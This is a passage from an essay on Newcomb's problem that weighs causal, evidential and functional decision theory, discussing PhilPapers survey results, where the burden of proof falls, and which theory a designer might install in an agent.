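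By Sjölander's measure, FDT seems to choose well against both kinds of predictor, since it recommends one box only if the forecast depends on how the agent decides. This is expected, because the measure is based on what would follow from changing how people decide. A causal theorist can accept all the figures and reply that they show what a policymaker should teach, not what someone facing two boxes should do. Sjölander acknowledges that the right measure depends on whose perspective one takes. Choosing a measure therefore reopens the disagreement about whether to judge acts or the procedures that produce them.

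### What philosophers think

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed professional philosophers in late 2020. Its *Survey Results* report that 31% favored one-boxing and 39% favored two-boxing. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory who answered, 73% (about 35 people) favored two-boxing and 21% (about 10) favored one-boxing.

The specialists' majority may deserve some weight, because they have thought longest about the arguments and a margin of more than three to one is hard to put down to chance. But people who find causal reasoning natural may also be more likely to enter a field in which CDT is the prevailing view. In the 2009 edition of the survey, philosophy undergraduates were almost evenly divided, with 18% for one box and 16% for two, while 21% of faculty favored one and 31% favored two. Either studying the arguments or this kind of selection could explain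 the difference. The survey's organizers do not claim that its results are a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophers' views tend to converge on the truth.

The survey question about boxes is also a poor measure of support for CDT. Ellery Eells was an evidentialist who favored taking both boxes, Spencer and Wells favor taking both but reject causal dominance, and Wolfgang Spohn argues that CDT recommends taking one box if we distinguish a decision from carrying it out. The survey therefore gives causalists some support for two-boxing, but less for the claim that only causes matter.

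It does not justify ignoring the minority either. Someone who matched her credences to the specialists' answers would have about 21% credence in one-boxing. Half that credence in EDT is enough for the evidentialist's wager to favor taking one box in the medical version of Newcomb's problem, even without any distant agents.

### Where the burden falls

The question of who has to prove what has no single answer, because the parties make several claims that call for different evidence.

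Causalists, evidentialists and FDT's defenders all bear a burden of proof. Everyone in the debate agrees that people should care about what their acts cause, so a causalist who says that nothing else matters needs an argument for that further claim. Gallow's identical boxes provide one, while Alice's bets and the exact copy count against the claim. An evidentialist who says that every correlation matters also goes beyond what everyone accepts, and she has to defend paying the sender of the termite letter. FDT's defenders have to explain why a shared computation matters when other common causes do not.

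Whether a useful correlation exists in a particular case is a separate question, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to act on it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* asks whether someone deciding whether to vote should imagine that only her own vote changes, or that the votes of everyone sufficiently similar change too. Suppose her candidate is ahead by 500 votes. If 600 supporters would all stay home whenever she did, her candidate would lose if she stayed home. If their choices are unrelated to hers, her staying home would make almost no difference. She can't learn which is true by accepting EDT or FDT, so she needs evidence about how those supporters decide. A general resemblance is not enough, as the dilemma between strangers with similar training showed.

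Critics of CDT have to meet the same standard. When they say that sellers will exploit agents who follow CDT, they need to show that somebody can predict those agents better than chance. Whether they can show this for people depends on how predictable people are in the situation. It is much easier to show for a deterministic program whose code the seller can read.

A third, practical claim is that people should design agents to follow a particular theory. Sjölander's measure suits this claim well because a designer can set the theory an agent follows. A designer who follows CDT should compare the effects of installing each theory. A causal theorist can therefore build a machine that takes one box and still hold that two-boxing is rational.

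The designer's burden of proof depends on the theory they choose. Someone who wants to install CDT should show that the agent will seldom meet predictors who can profit from it, or that it can protect itself when it does. Someone who proposes EDT should show the same about people who send misleading good news, and should check that the agent will not pay to avoid useful information. A designer who prefers FDT must first specify which other processes count as running the agent's procedure. Philosophers can discuss the hitchhiker without a general rule for this, but a program that applies FDT to unfamiliar cases needs one.
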